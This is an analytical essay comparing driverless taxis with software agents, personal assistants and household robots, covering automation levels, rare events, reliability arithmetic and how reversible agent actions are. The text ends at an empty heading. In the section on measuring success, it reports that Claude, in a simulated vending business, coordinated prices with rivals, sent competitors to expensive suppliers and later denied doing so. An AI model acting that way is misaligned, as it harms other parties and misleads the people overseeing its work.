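# What self-driving cars show about general AI in other open-ended work

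## The question, and the terms it needs

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software steers, brakes and watches the road in place of a human driver. In his 2019 blog post *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 kilometres an hour on the autobahn outside Munich. Google began its own project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo, a company that, like Google, is owned by Alphabet. By 2 September 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis served 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

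People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some conclude that driving needed something close to general intelligence. Software handled ordinary traffic fairly early, but engineers then spent many years on rare situations, such as a police officer waving cars past a collision, that require a broad understanding of the world as well as driving skill. On this view, other work with as many surprises will have to wait for systems with the same understanding.

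Other people conclude from the same taxis that narrow systems suffice. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars crashed less often than human drivers on the roads it studied, but none of them can write a letter or book a flight. If these people are right, narrow systems could take over a good deal of difficult work, and might do it more safely than general ones.

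The claim that general intelligence would bring the ability to drive is easily confused with the claim that driving requires general intelligence. Brooks argues in his post that a machine with human-level general intelligence could surely drive a car, so driving is a "lower bound" on such intelligence and ought to arrive first. But he grants in the same passage that a self-driving car does not need general intelligence. When a reader took him to mean that the lack of it was holding the cars back, he replied that he had not claimed this. The history of driverless taxis bears on the two claims differently.

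### Levels of automation and the operating domain

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) sorts driving features into six levels according to how they divide the work between the human and the system. Three of the levels are enough to follow the argument about taxis.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, while a human driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. At Level 4 the system does all the driving, but only under stated conditions. It must also handle its own failures, for instance by parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, and no one has to be ready to take over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever and whenever a human driver could, at least within its region of the world, though it may still pull over to wait out a white-out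 snowstorm. According to IIHS, no Level 5 vehicle existed in July 2026.

The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* (2026), describes Level 4 in a new shorthand as automated driving under defined conditions, with human driving "not needed to mitigate risk". SAE International warns that the shorthand is not the definition. The qualification about risk means that a person may still help a stuck Level 4 car get moving, as long as nobody has to drive it to keep it safe.

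A vehicle's operational design domain, or operating domain for short, is the set of stated conditions in which it is meant to work, such as places, speeds, weather and hours. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles an hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so that vehicle is outside its operating domain if it is on the base at night.

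A level number therefore indicates little about how hard the driving is. Shuttles that run on a fixed, fenced-off course at an airport count as Level 4, and SAE International points out that such vehicles have existed for decades. A lower-level system that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is a much greater technical feat. "Level 4" means that no human has to drive within the system's operating domain, so anyone who cites driverless taxis as proof that machines can or can't do something should specify both the level and the domain.

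For a taxi, the most visible limit is the geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the vehicle will not drive itself. A boundary lets the company prepare. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the company's detailed street maps as another input alongside the sensors, a kind of memory that frees the onboard computer to work on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Rivals, including Tesla, doubt that such maps are necessary. With or without them, a geofence limits where the car goes but does very little to limit what may happen there, which is the source of most of the difficulty of driving.

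### The long tail

The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a system is safe. Vanhoucke's lecture slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, give examples from the road, including falling trees, flooding, unsupervised toddlers, a falling skateboarder, and a barbecue grill dropping off a truck.

Some invented numbers show why the tail is so hard to cover. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare situation, and each occurs on average once in 100 million miles. A car then meets one of them every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet that drives a million miles a week meets about a hundred a week, but waits nearly two years, on average, for any particular kind. After 100 million miles, about 37 per cent of the kinds (1/e) would still be unseen, and the fleet would still meet a new kind roughly every 27,000 miles. Real tails are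 probably worse, because some kinds are rarer than others. The kinds still unseen after long experience tend to be the rarest, which take even longer to appear.

The calculation also assumes that rare situations arrive one at a time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and every Waymo car in the affected streets met the same rare situation at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's software already treated a dark signal as a four-way stop, but that a car would sometimes ask for confirmation before it crossed. According to Waymo's account, quoted in a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests piled up, some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Even if a fleet has the right rule for a rare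 event, it can have too few people to answer requests when many cars meet that event at the same time.

How a modern taxi is supposed to handle the tail is clearest from one case, which Waymo describes in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A vehicle is on fire in the road ahead. (The company offers this as an illustration of its design and does not report it as an event.)

1. The sensors record the scene. Cameras supply colour and detail, lidar measures distances with laser light, and radar tracks speeds and works through rain, fog or dust.
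2. A fast neural network merges the three streams into objects with positions and types. Geometry alone gives no reason to stop, since the lane beside the fire may be empty.
3. A vision-language model, which is a network that handles both images and text, processes the camera pictures. Waymo trained this model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI model, and then tuned it on driving data. Its contribution is a signal that this is a scene to avoid, even though the lane is clear.
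4. Another network combines the outputs of steps 2 and 3, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a path for the car: a different route, or a turn back the way it came.
5. A separate validation layer checks the path against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it would risk a collision. The car then drives the path that passes.

Waymo found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness, so the one in the car never steers. It supplies hints, while the faster network makes the split-second driving decisions.

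A case from Austin, Texas, shows another route from sensors to response, and it went wrong. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it came upon a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to remote assistance, the off-site staff who help driverless vehicles with situations they cannot resolve, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, though nobody was hurt.

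That morning the software stopped correctly and the person gave the wrong answer. We can't conclude much from this, because Austin's school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses, Waymo had filed a software recall the month before, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. But the incident does show a limit to the word "driverless". Although the car could steer itself, it depended on a person, at least that once, to interpret what was in front of it.

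### General training and general scope

Whether Waymo's taxi counts as a narrow system depends on which of two properties a person has in mind. General training means training on data much broader than the task the system will perform. General scope means permission and ability to pursue many kinds of goal by many kinds of action. A system can have the first without the second, as in the burning-car example. The vision-language model draws on what Gemini learned from material unrelated to traffic, but the system as a whole only drives passengers to the destinations they choose.

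The airport shuttle has neither property. A general agent, meaning an AI system of general scope that plans and acts over many steps, normally has both. The remaining combination, wide powers with narrow training, is possible but seems to have little use.

Distinguishing scope from training resolves a fair amount of disagreement. People who say that driverless taxis vindicate narrow AI are right about scope but, for the present generation of cars, wrong about training. People who say that the long tail of rare situations forced engineers to reach for general intelligence may be right about training, but those situations have not yet forced anyone to give a taxi wider powers.

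Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS's chronology, about three years before Google released Gemini. So general training of this kind was not necessary for a driverless service in one favourable place. Such training may have been necessary, or merely convenient, for reaching more places with fewer surprises. Waymo's own descriptions don't show which, because they include no comparison of the same car with and without the Gemini-trained model.

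The industry's loudest technical dispute is over how much of the driving to give to a single trained network, which is a separate matter from either property. Waymo began with many small specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and one for traffic lights, and has moved to fewer, larger foundation models, which are trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further, to end-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor input into driving with few or no hand-built stages between. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that purely end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The reporter added that this claim served Waymo's commercial interest and did not settle the matter. Both approaches produce a system that drives, so a win for end-to-end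 networks would be evidence for learning over hand-built structure but would not answer the question of scope.

### Open-ended tasks

A task is open-ended if nobody can list in advance its goals, the actions it permits, or the situations it may bring. Any one of these is enough. Driving qualifies because of its situations, as the grill and the skateboarder show, but not because of its goals or actions. SAE International's definition of the "dynamic driving task" excludes trip scheduling and the choice of destinations, which leaves essentially steering, speeding up, slowing down, watching the road and signalling.

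Three other kinds of open-ended work make useful comparisons.

- A **software agent** receives a request such as "find out why the invoices are wrong and fix it". It reads a company's code, edits files, runs commands and tests the result. The request leaves a good deal unsaid about what would count as a fix, and a command line permits almost any action a computer can perform.
- A **personal assistant** has access to its user's email, calendar and bank account. Its goals change with every request. It can send messages and money to strangers, and it receives messages from strangers too, some of whom may write them in order to mislead it.
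- A **household robot** cooks, cleans and tidies in people's homes. Its situations are as varied as those on the road, no two kitchens being alike, and its list of physical actions is much longer than a car's. "Tidy up" is also a far vaguer goal than an address.

A taxi company can let its passengers decide where to go, but people who use an AI assistant are paying partly for help deciding what to do. An assistant that accepted only fully specified orders would be less useful, though possibly safer.

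### What the evidence can show

A clean test would give a narrow system and a general agent the same open-ended job under the same conditions and count the failures. No such test exists for driving, because every system in taxi service is narrow in scope. The available evidence is partial, and the different kinds of evidence would differ in what they could establish even if they were perfect.

Arguments from driving to AI in general can show what would follow if the two were alike. Showing that they are alike requires comparing driving with software agents, assistants and robots, feature by feature. Comparisons between taxi fleets that drive in mapped areas and neural networks meant to drive on any road can show which design handles rare situations better, which is evidence about training and engineering. Crash statistics can show that a fleet is safer than human drivers, but only in the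 places and conditions where it drove, and they require a count of miles driven and a human crash rate for the same roads. Whether comparable data exist for an agent that handles email is a separate, serious question.

Money and law bear on the question less directly. If handling the tail of rare situations cost the self-driving industry many billions of dollars, that helps in judging which other industries could pay to do the same. If regulators or the fear of lawsuits kept the taxis narrow, their narrowness is weak evidence about what the technology itself required.

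Evidence from outside driving helps avoid mistaking one industry's pattern for a general rule. Studies of office work can show whether flawed systems are worth using where error tolerance is high, meaning that people can catch, undo or absorb mistakes with little effort or harm. Radiology, translation and warehouse work have their own histories of automation, and a pattern found only in driving deserves less weight than one that also appears in those fields. Robot experiments allow a comparison that taxi fleets don't. A laboratory can train one model on data from a single machine and another on data from many, then run both on the same task to measure how much the wider training helped.

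## Arguments that reason from driving to AI in general

Most people who reason from driving to AI in general argue that self-driving cars took far longer than optimists expected, so other kinds of AI probably will too. Others start from the recent success of self-driving taxis.

### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks turned his lower bound into a forecast in May 2019. By artificial general intelligence (AGI) he meant a machine with human-level abilities across the board, and his argument runs as follows:

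1. AGI could drive a car, so it can't arrive before a machine that drives like a person.
2. Such a machine is 30 to 50 years away. (Brooks took this figure from Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and then ran Aurora, a start-up in the same business.)
3. So AGI is at least 30 to 50 years away, and probably further, because driving is a very low bound.

Brooks's inference is valid, but the same premise can also support an early date for self-driving cars. If AGI can't come before human-like driving, because an AGI could do the driving, then good evidence that AGI is ten years away is equally good evidence that cars will be able to drive anywhere within ten years. Urmson forecast how long engineers would take to build driving systems, and his figure holds only if AGI doesn't arrive first. Brooks's conclusion therefore partly assumes that AGI will not come early. Still, engineers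 in 2019 knew much more about building self-driving cars than about building AGI, so it was reasonable to use the driving forecast to constrain the AGI forecast.

The figure also combines the time to develop the technology with the time to roll it out. One of Brooks's commenters quoted Urmson as expecting small deployments within five years, then a phase-in over the next 30 to 50. A phase-in takes decades partly because factories have to build new cars and owners have to give up old ones, which has no bearing on AGI. Brooks replied that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was decades off. He also said, correctly, that the early deployments would be confined to limited areas.

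In the same post, Brooks set conditions for calling something an autonomous taxi: it has no safety driver, members of the public choose the destination and pay, and it drives on ordinary streets full of human drivers. Waymo's cars now meet these conditions, though not his further demand that passengers can go anywhere an ordinary taxi would take them. The claim that AGI must come after Level 4 taxis only sets a lower bound on when AGI arrives, and now that such taxis exist, it is consistent with AGI coming next year or in a century.

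No Level 5 vehicle exists, so the bound it places on AGI still stands. But the bound assumes that a generally intelligent machine could drive, which is less obvious than it looked in 2019. Waymo found vision-language models too slow to steer. A system might surpass people at law and chemistry and still react too slowly for traffic. It could presumably write software that drives, but for a while many people would call it AGI even though it could not drive a car.

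### From a good demonstration to a reliable product

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, drew a more modest lesson in 2023. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how long AGI would take, he said he kept himself grounded by thinking about Teslas. Their self-driving software seemed to do everything but was clearly far from reliable, and he thought language models might be in a similar position. Patel then asked what the reason would be if these models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but his best explanation was unreliability, because people who have to double-check every answer gain much less from asking.

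In driving or any other work, the range of things a system can do is weak evidence of how often it fails. Suppose a car makes a ten-mile demonstration drive without a mistake. If it fails *r* times per mile on average, the chance of ten clean miles is e^(−10*r*), which drops below 5 per cent only when *r* exceeds 0.3. So the drive rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about one every three miles, but it doesn't show whether the car fails every 50 miles or every 100,000.

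To infer that language models will also take many years to become reliable, we'd need to know how reliable they have to be and how much work that takes. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave Patel his view on both in *AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He recalled a perfect Waymo ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and 11 years later he thought the job was nowhere near done. He attributed the delay to a "march of nines". A system that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, one that works 99 per cent of the time has two, and he said each further nine takes the same amount of work. By his loose count, Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there. Where failure does serious harm, as in driving or in software that holds millions of people's records, a product needs several more nines than a demonstration does. He expected agents that could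 stand in for an employee to take about a decade.

Taken literally, two or three nines in five years means 20 to 30 months per nine, so going from 90 to 99.999 per cent would take roughly seven to ten years. This is close to Karpathy's estimate of a decade for agents, but it doesn't independently support that estimate, because he described it as an intuition and formed much of it at Tesla. Even if each nine takes the same amount of work, it takes the same amount of time only if the effort spent each year stays constant.

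Whether each nine takes the same amount of work depends on how the frequencies of rare situations are distributed. Take the invented fleet from the previous section, which faces 10,000 kinds of rare situation, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Suppose the car fails on every kind it has never met and handles every kind it has met. It starts with one failure per 10,000 miles. After 230 million miles, a tenth of the kinds remain unseen and the car fails once per 100,000 miles. After another 230 million, it fails once per million. Each nine takes the same mileage, as Karpathy says. Now suppose that rarity varies, with as many kinds occurring once in a billion miles as once in 100 million, and so on for rarer kinds. Then the failure rate is inversely proportional to total mileage, so each nine takes ten times as many miles as the one before. Engineers also use simulation and general training,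 which reduce the need to meet each situation on the road. Karpathy's rule is an experienced engineer's impression and shouldn't be treated as a law.

The nines matter for agents because errors compound over long tasks. If a task has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and any error ruins the result, the whole task succeeds about 37 per cent of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9 per cent per step it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and at 99.99 per cent, 99 per cent of the time. A task ten times as long needs roughly one more nine per step to keep the same success rate. However, the formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them. An agent that fails on 1 per cent of steps can gain a nine by catching and fixing nine out of ten of its errors, since only 0.1 per cent of steps then end in an uncorrected error.

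The number of nines depends on the unit, so a taxi with five nines is not necessarily far more reliable than an agent with two. The table shows the reliability of one hypothetical car, which fails once per 100,000 miles, in four different units.

| Unit | Average failures per unit | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|
| One second at 25 mph | 1 in 14.4 million | 99.999993% |
| One mile | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |
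| A five-mile ride | 1 in 20,000 | 99.995% |
| A year of 50,000 miles | 1 in 2 | 61% |

The same car can be 99.99999% reliable per second but less than 90% reliable per year. An AI agent's reliability also depends on the unit, since a "task" may last two minutes or two weeks and a "step" may be one keystroke or one finished document. Comparing cars with agents would require a common unit, such as hours of work, and some agreement on what counts as a failure.

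Patel ran into this problem in the interview. He suggested that a human driver makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be hard to release. His two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year, several times what an ordinary driver covers. He then pointed out that an agent writes code continuously, so it would produce seven years of a person's output in much less time. An agent that made as many errors per line as a human programmer would therefore break things much more often per month.

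Patel also gave several reasons why the analogy with driving might mislead. He said much of the time spent developing self-driving cars went into perception and enough common sense to understand someone waving traffic down a side road, and language models now have a good deal of that. Adapting them to a new kind of work might then be like expanding a working self-driving taxi service to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy was unsure how much the models provide without further work, since they still have many gaps. He readily agreed that copying software is far easier than building cars. A taxi company has to buy more vehicles to add capacity, and in October 2025 he thought Waymo's service was still uneconomical. These concessions weaken the case for expecting agents to take as long as cars did, but errors would still compound over long tasks.

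### How quickly people learn to drive

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used driving to compare how people and AI systems learn. In Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), he observes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drive less reliably. LeCun (2024) repeated the comparison in lecture slides at Harvard, alongside the remark "We are missing something really big!" He suggests that the missing piece is a world model, an internal model of how things behave that lets a person predict what will happen in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a teenager who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery.

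The usual reply to the comparison with a teenage driver is that it leaves out most of what the teenager had already learned. Knoche, in a post on the forum LessWrong, writes that people spend roughly two decades on general learning before they adapt to driving in thirty hours. A researcher whose diagram Knoche had borrowed agreed that the raw comparison was unfair, and said he had meant only that AGI does not exist yet.

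In his 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a teenager learns to drive with at least three to four orders of magnitude less data than Waymo and Tesla needed, even counting about 16 years of childhood. He doesn't show the calculation, and a rough version gives a smaller gap for Waymo. At an assumed 20 miles an hour, its 200 million autonomous miles took 10 million hours, which is 500,000 times the teenager's 20 hours of practice. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 90,000 hours, so counting childhood reduces the ratio to about a hundred. Including simulated miles or recordings from Tesla customers' cars would raise it again. Hours are a crude measure, because a child spends most of them looking at things other than roads.

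Some of the remaining gap may come from evolution. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Sutskever, by then at the start-up SSI, told Patel that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive, despite having seen little outside his parents' house. People may inherit much of their vision, since our ancestors needed to see well for millions of years. Sutskever therefore put more weight on mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for, and which people still learn from comparatively few examples. If he is right, driving is among the worse examples for LeCun's purpose. Patel doubts that evolution explains so much, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the contents of a large model.

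Size is another possible explanation, because a network that has to run on a car's computer is small. Patel argues that size can't close the gap, using a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Loss measures the model's prediction error, *N* is the network's number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers split a fixed computing budget optimally between *N* and *D*, the *N* term is about 0.8 times the *D* term. An infinitely large network would remove the *N* term, so developers could reach the same loss with about a ninth of the data, which matches Patel's figure of roughly ten.

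But the ceiling applies only to a network whose size already suits its data. If a car's computer keeps the network so small that the *N* term is nine times the *D* term, the same formula allows a saving of more than a thousandfold. No one has shown that the formula holds for driving, but the cars' need for data might reflect their hardware as much as any missing principle of intelligence. Nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment, which would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience and then 30 hours in a car, with no limit on the size of its computer.

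Even if LeCun is right about learning, an AI that learns inefficiently can still do useful and profitable work, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over every copy. Patel makes this point about office work, and Waymo offers some support for it, since its heavy use of data did not stop it from opening a taxi service. Slow learning matters more in jobs that regularly produce problems nobody could have trained for. Patel counts software engineering among these jobs, and he would bet that demand for human engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

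### How much one case can support

The delay in driving is a single observation, so it should shift our trust in forecasters, but only modestly. Suppose (the probabilities are invented) that in 2016 an optimist gave a 60 per cent chance that driverless taxis would serve ten American cities by mid-2023, and a sceptic gave 20 per cent. The optimist had therefore given the missed date a 40 per cent chance and the sceptic 80 per cent, so an onlooker who had trusted both equally should now trust the sceptic twice as much as the optimist. Waymo alone was serving 14 cities about three years after that date, though. Elon Musk's forecasts deserve a harsher verdict. Brooks quotes him promising "complete autonomy" by 2017 and, in 2019, a million cars within a year that would need no attention from their drivers.

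People who favour narrow AI argue that open-ended work does not need general agents, because self-driving taxis do it without being general. This refutes the claim that *all* open-ended work needs them, because one counterexample is enough. A commenter on Brooks's post had predicted that fully autonomous cars would need something close to complete AGI, and Brooks was unsure. That prediction has failed for Level 4 cars inside mapped cities.

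A defender of the old claim could object that remote assistance staff still supply the general intelligence. Karpathy suspects something similar. He told Patel that companies had moved the person out of sight without removing them, though he admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. The Austin school bus case gives the objection some support. But staff who answer a car's questions don't give its software new abilities, and the car does most of its driving without them. Self-driving cars are therefore still a counterexample to the claim that the *AI* must have general scope, but a much weaker one to the claim that someone with a general understanding of the world must be available when the AI gets stuck.

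The success of self-driving cars can't show that all open-ended work can be done without general agents. That inference would require other tasks to resemble driving in whatever made narrow software sufficient there, probably its restricted goals and actions. The request to fix the invoices restricts neither, so we couldn't learn from any number of safe taxi rides whether narrow software could carry it out.

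## How driving differs from other open-ended tasks

People give a self-driving taxi its destination, and the industry's definition of the dynamic driving task excludes choosing one. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy, defines the task the same way as SAE International.

The exclusion depends on dividing driving into three kinds of effort. Strategic effort means deciding whether, when and where to go, and by what route. Tactical effort means making decisions in traffic, such as when to overtake and how fast to drive. Operational effort means making split-second corrections to steering and braking. A taxi company's software may choose the route and even the destination, but SAE International still classes those choices as "user-determined". The user in that case is whoever sends out the cars.

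One could define a similar core for office work by leaving out all the decisions about what is worth doing, but this would leave out far more than it does in driving. A taxi passenger supplies the missing part by giving one address. Someone who wants the invoices fixed would have to specify which ones count as wrong, whether to correct those that customers have already paid, and who must approve a refund. They might not think of these questions until the agent has opened the files.

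A taxi's goal is also easy to change. If the passenger picks a new address halfway, the car plans another route without having to undo anything. Agents that work on websites handle such changes less well. In the experiments in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), researchers added to, revised or withdrew requests while agents built on six strong language models were carrying them out. The agents often continued with outdated assumptions or gave answers that no longer matched the request.

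### Eight features side by side

| Feature | Driverless taxi | Software agent | Personal assistant | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | Two main ones, steering and speed | No fixed number; any command the computer accepts | No fixed number; any message, booking or payment its accounts allow | About 7 for one arm and gripper, 17 for two arms on wheels, more with fingers |
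| Who sets the goal | Passenger, as an address | User, in a request that leaves much open | User, afresh with each request | Household, often vaguely |
| How far shared rules constrain others | Strongly, though people break them | Strongly for other programs, weakly for colleagues | Weakly; strangers may lie | Hardly; children and pets follow few rules |
| Length of plan | Seconds for a manoeuvre, minutes for a trip | Minutes to hours, sometimes longer | Minutes to months | Minutes to hours |
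| Speed of feedback | Fractions of a second | Seconds for a test, weeks for a hidden fault | Often days or weeks | Seconds for a dropped cup, hours for a spoiled meal |
| Is stopping a safe fallback? | Usually, if the car can reach a good spot | In a copy, yes; in a live system, only at certain points | Often not, once money or promises have gone out | Usually, but not with a pan on the stove |
| Can it sense the state? | Mostly, apart from hidden objects and intentions | Files exactly, users' wishes poorly | Poorly, since much depends on other people | Partly; cupboards, weight and grip cause trouble |
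| How success is judged | Safe, legal arrival | Tests, which may miss faults | The user's opinion, or money | The household's opinion |

Placing an object in space takes three numbers for its position and three for its orientation, so a robot arm needs at least six independent joints to put its gripper anywhere at any angle. A motor to open and close the gripper brings the total to seven. Two such arms on a base that can roll in any direction and turn give the robot 17 numbers to control. Fingers add many more, and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a common research model, has 20 independently driven joints.

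Counting controls makes less sense for software, and the number of possible actions is enormous in both kinds of work. A 20-character command drawn from the 95 printable ASCII characters could be any of about 10^39 strings, though most are gibberish, and a car that adjusts its steering and speed ten times a second also has an astronomical number of ways to drive for a minute. The more important difference is that turning the wheel slightly more puts the car in a slightly different place, so a self-driving system can check a few hundred candidate paths and be fairly confident about the ones in between. One wrong character in a command may delete a folder when the agent meant to delete a file, and checking similar commands wouldn't reveal that.

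Plans differ in length and in how much they depend on earlier decisions. When a passenger gets out of a taxi, the next trip starts almost afresh, whereas a business inherits all its earlier decisions. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, handling stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees over many millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). An order that the agent misjudges in February can still leave it short of cash in June. Andon Labs, which designed the test, also runs real vending machines, whose agents make decisions that a taxi doesn't face. By August 2025 it had installed seven, and their agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

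Driving's advantage in the last row of the table is larger than it first appears. Engineers have agreed on ways to measure the driving task itself, such as those in SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which focus on safety and leave out matters such as dealings with passengers. Profit is an obvious score for a business, but a poor guide to whether an agent behaved well. Futurism reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, coordinated prices with its rivals in the simulated market and sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which it later denied. Both tactics can raise profit. A taxi that drove badly would tend to leave evidence that its operator could measure, such as speeding or a near miss.

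### The safe stop

A car in trouble can usually stop. SAE International calls the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. For a Level 4 car, SAE International describes a process with roughly these steps:

1. Something ends normal driving. A component fails, or the car finds itself outside its operating domain, for example because fog has come down.
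2. The automated system keeps driving while it prepares to stop. It may limit its own speed and steering, and it may operate outside its domain for a while.
3. The car's response takes account of the relative risks of carrying on, pulling off the road and stopping where it is. On a freeway, it might leave the active lanes before it stops.
4. The car moves to the chosen spot, turns on its hazard lights, switches off its propulsion and calls for roadside help.
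5. If the failure has disabled the automated system itself, as when the main and backup power both go, the car can't carry out steps 2 to 4. A simpler function of the vehicle may then bring it to a halt in its lane. SAE International does not count this as reaching a minimal risk condition.

Stopping safely therefore takes engineering, including backup power, and it isn't harmless, as the waiting cars in San Francisco's power cut showed. But once the car is on the shoulder, its situation changes slowly, and a person can retrieve it.

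Stopping a software agent prevents further actions but may leave its work in a dangerous state. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database. It copies the records, switches the company's programs over one by one, and then deletes the old database. If it halts during the copying, the company can keep using the old database. If it halts during the switch, some programs write to the old database and others to the new one, so the two sets of records increasingly differ. If it halts during the deletion, the company may have no complete copy to go back to. The migration has safe stopping points only where the engineers arranged them.

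Whether a halt is safe depends largely on whether somebody can undo what the agent has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file.
- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, such as creating a file and deleting it.
- *Compensable* actions have only an approximate remedy. An agent can follow a mistaken email with a correction, or cancel a ticket for a fee.
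- *Irreversible* actions have no remedy at an acceptable cost, such as a payment that has settled.

They conclude that a better planner can't remove the loss from a compensable action that no longer fits the goal, and that an irreversible action that no longer fits the goal rules out full success. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, as they acknowledge, so the classification of actions is the useful part. They also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's tools whose actions are idempotent or reversible. This ratio is a rough guide at best, because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with nine read-only tools and one payment tool scores 0.9 whether it pays one bill or a thousand.

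Programmers were working on how to undo partly completed processes long before language models. *POLAR* (2026) traces the current methods to the saga pattern of 1987, which pairs each step of a long process with a compensating step and runs the compensating steps in reverse order if something fails. Writing these steps by hand requires foreseeing every path the agent might take, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) rejects as untenable, so the long tail of rare cases is a problem for recovery code too. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent restored from a saved copy may repeat actions such as payments unless the system records which ones have already taken effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering, found that only 27 of 435 works, about 6 per cent, offered any rollback mechanism.

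The nearest substitute for a safe stop is to postpone the dangerous steps. *Cordon* (2026) presents software that holds an agent's irreversible actions and releases them only after checking the task as a whole. It passed all 15 of its tests of resuming after a rollback and cut average task time by about a quarter, not counting time spent waiting for a person's approval. Postponement can't help when a later step needs an answer from outside. For example, an agent has to send its message to a supplier before it can receive a quote.

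### A blocked road and a vanished supplier

Suppose a fallen tree blocks the street in front of a driverless taxi. The car detects the tree and stops. It can turn round, take another street, or perhaps pass on the other side of the road, and the software can check each of these paths for collisions. If the car can't decide, it asks remote assistance, whose training now has industry guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2026). The passenger's destination stays the same, and within a minute or so the car's movement shows whether the new plan works. If a second tree has fallen behind the car, it waits until somebody arrives, and the passenger is late and may decide to walk.

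Suppose a purchasing agent has ordered 400 pump seals that a factory needs by the first of the month. It has paid a 30 per cent deposit, cancelled a reserve order with another firm and promised the factory manager a delivery date, but then the supplier stops answering. Vending-Bench 2 deliberately includes this kind of problem. Andon Labs notes, in a passage quoted by Futurism, that "trusted suppliers can go out of business".

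The agent first has to notice that something is wrong, when its only evidence is that the supplier hasn't replied. The supplier may be bankrupt or on holiday, or its replies may be going to a spam folder. The company pays twice if the agent reorders too early, and the factory runs out of seals if it waits too long.

Stopping doesn't help, because the deposit is gone, the reserve order remains cancelled and the factory keeps using up its stock. In the terms used by Zhai and colleagues, looking up prices was idempotent. The agent can try to compensate for the cancelled order by placing it again, perhaps at a higher price, and for its promise by sending the manager a correction. Paying the deposit may be irreversible.

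The agent has no set list of remaining options. It could find another seller, accept a slightly different seal, buy second-hand, borrow from a neighbouring factory or ask the manager to slow production. The choice depends on whether the company cares most about the date, the price or the specification, and the original request probably didn't include that priority. A new seller who learns that the order is urgent can raise the price, and a fraudster can claim to have taken over the old supplier's business and ask for the balance. Contract law and fraud law apply to both, but courts take months to act. The agent may not learn whether it chose well until the seals arrive and someone tries to fit them.

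A human buyer would struggle with much of this too. Unlike the car, the agent has time to deliberate, which is a large advantage. It can spend an hour comparing sellers, ask three people for advice and draft ten plans before committing to one.

### Where driving is the harder task

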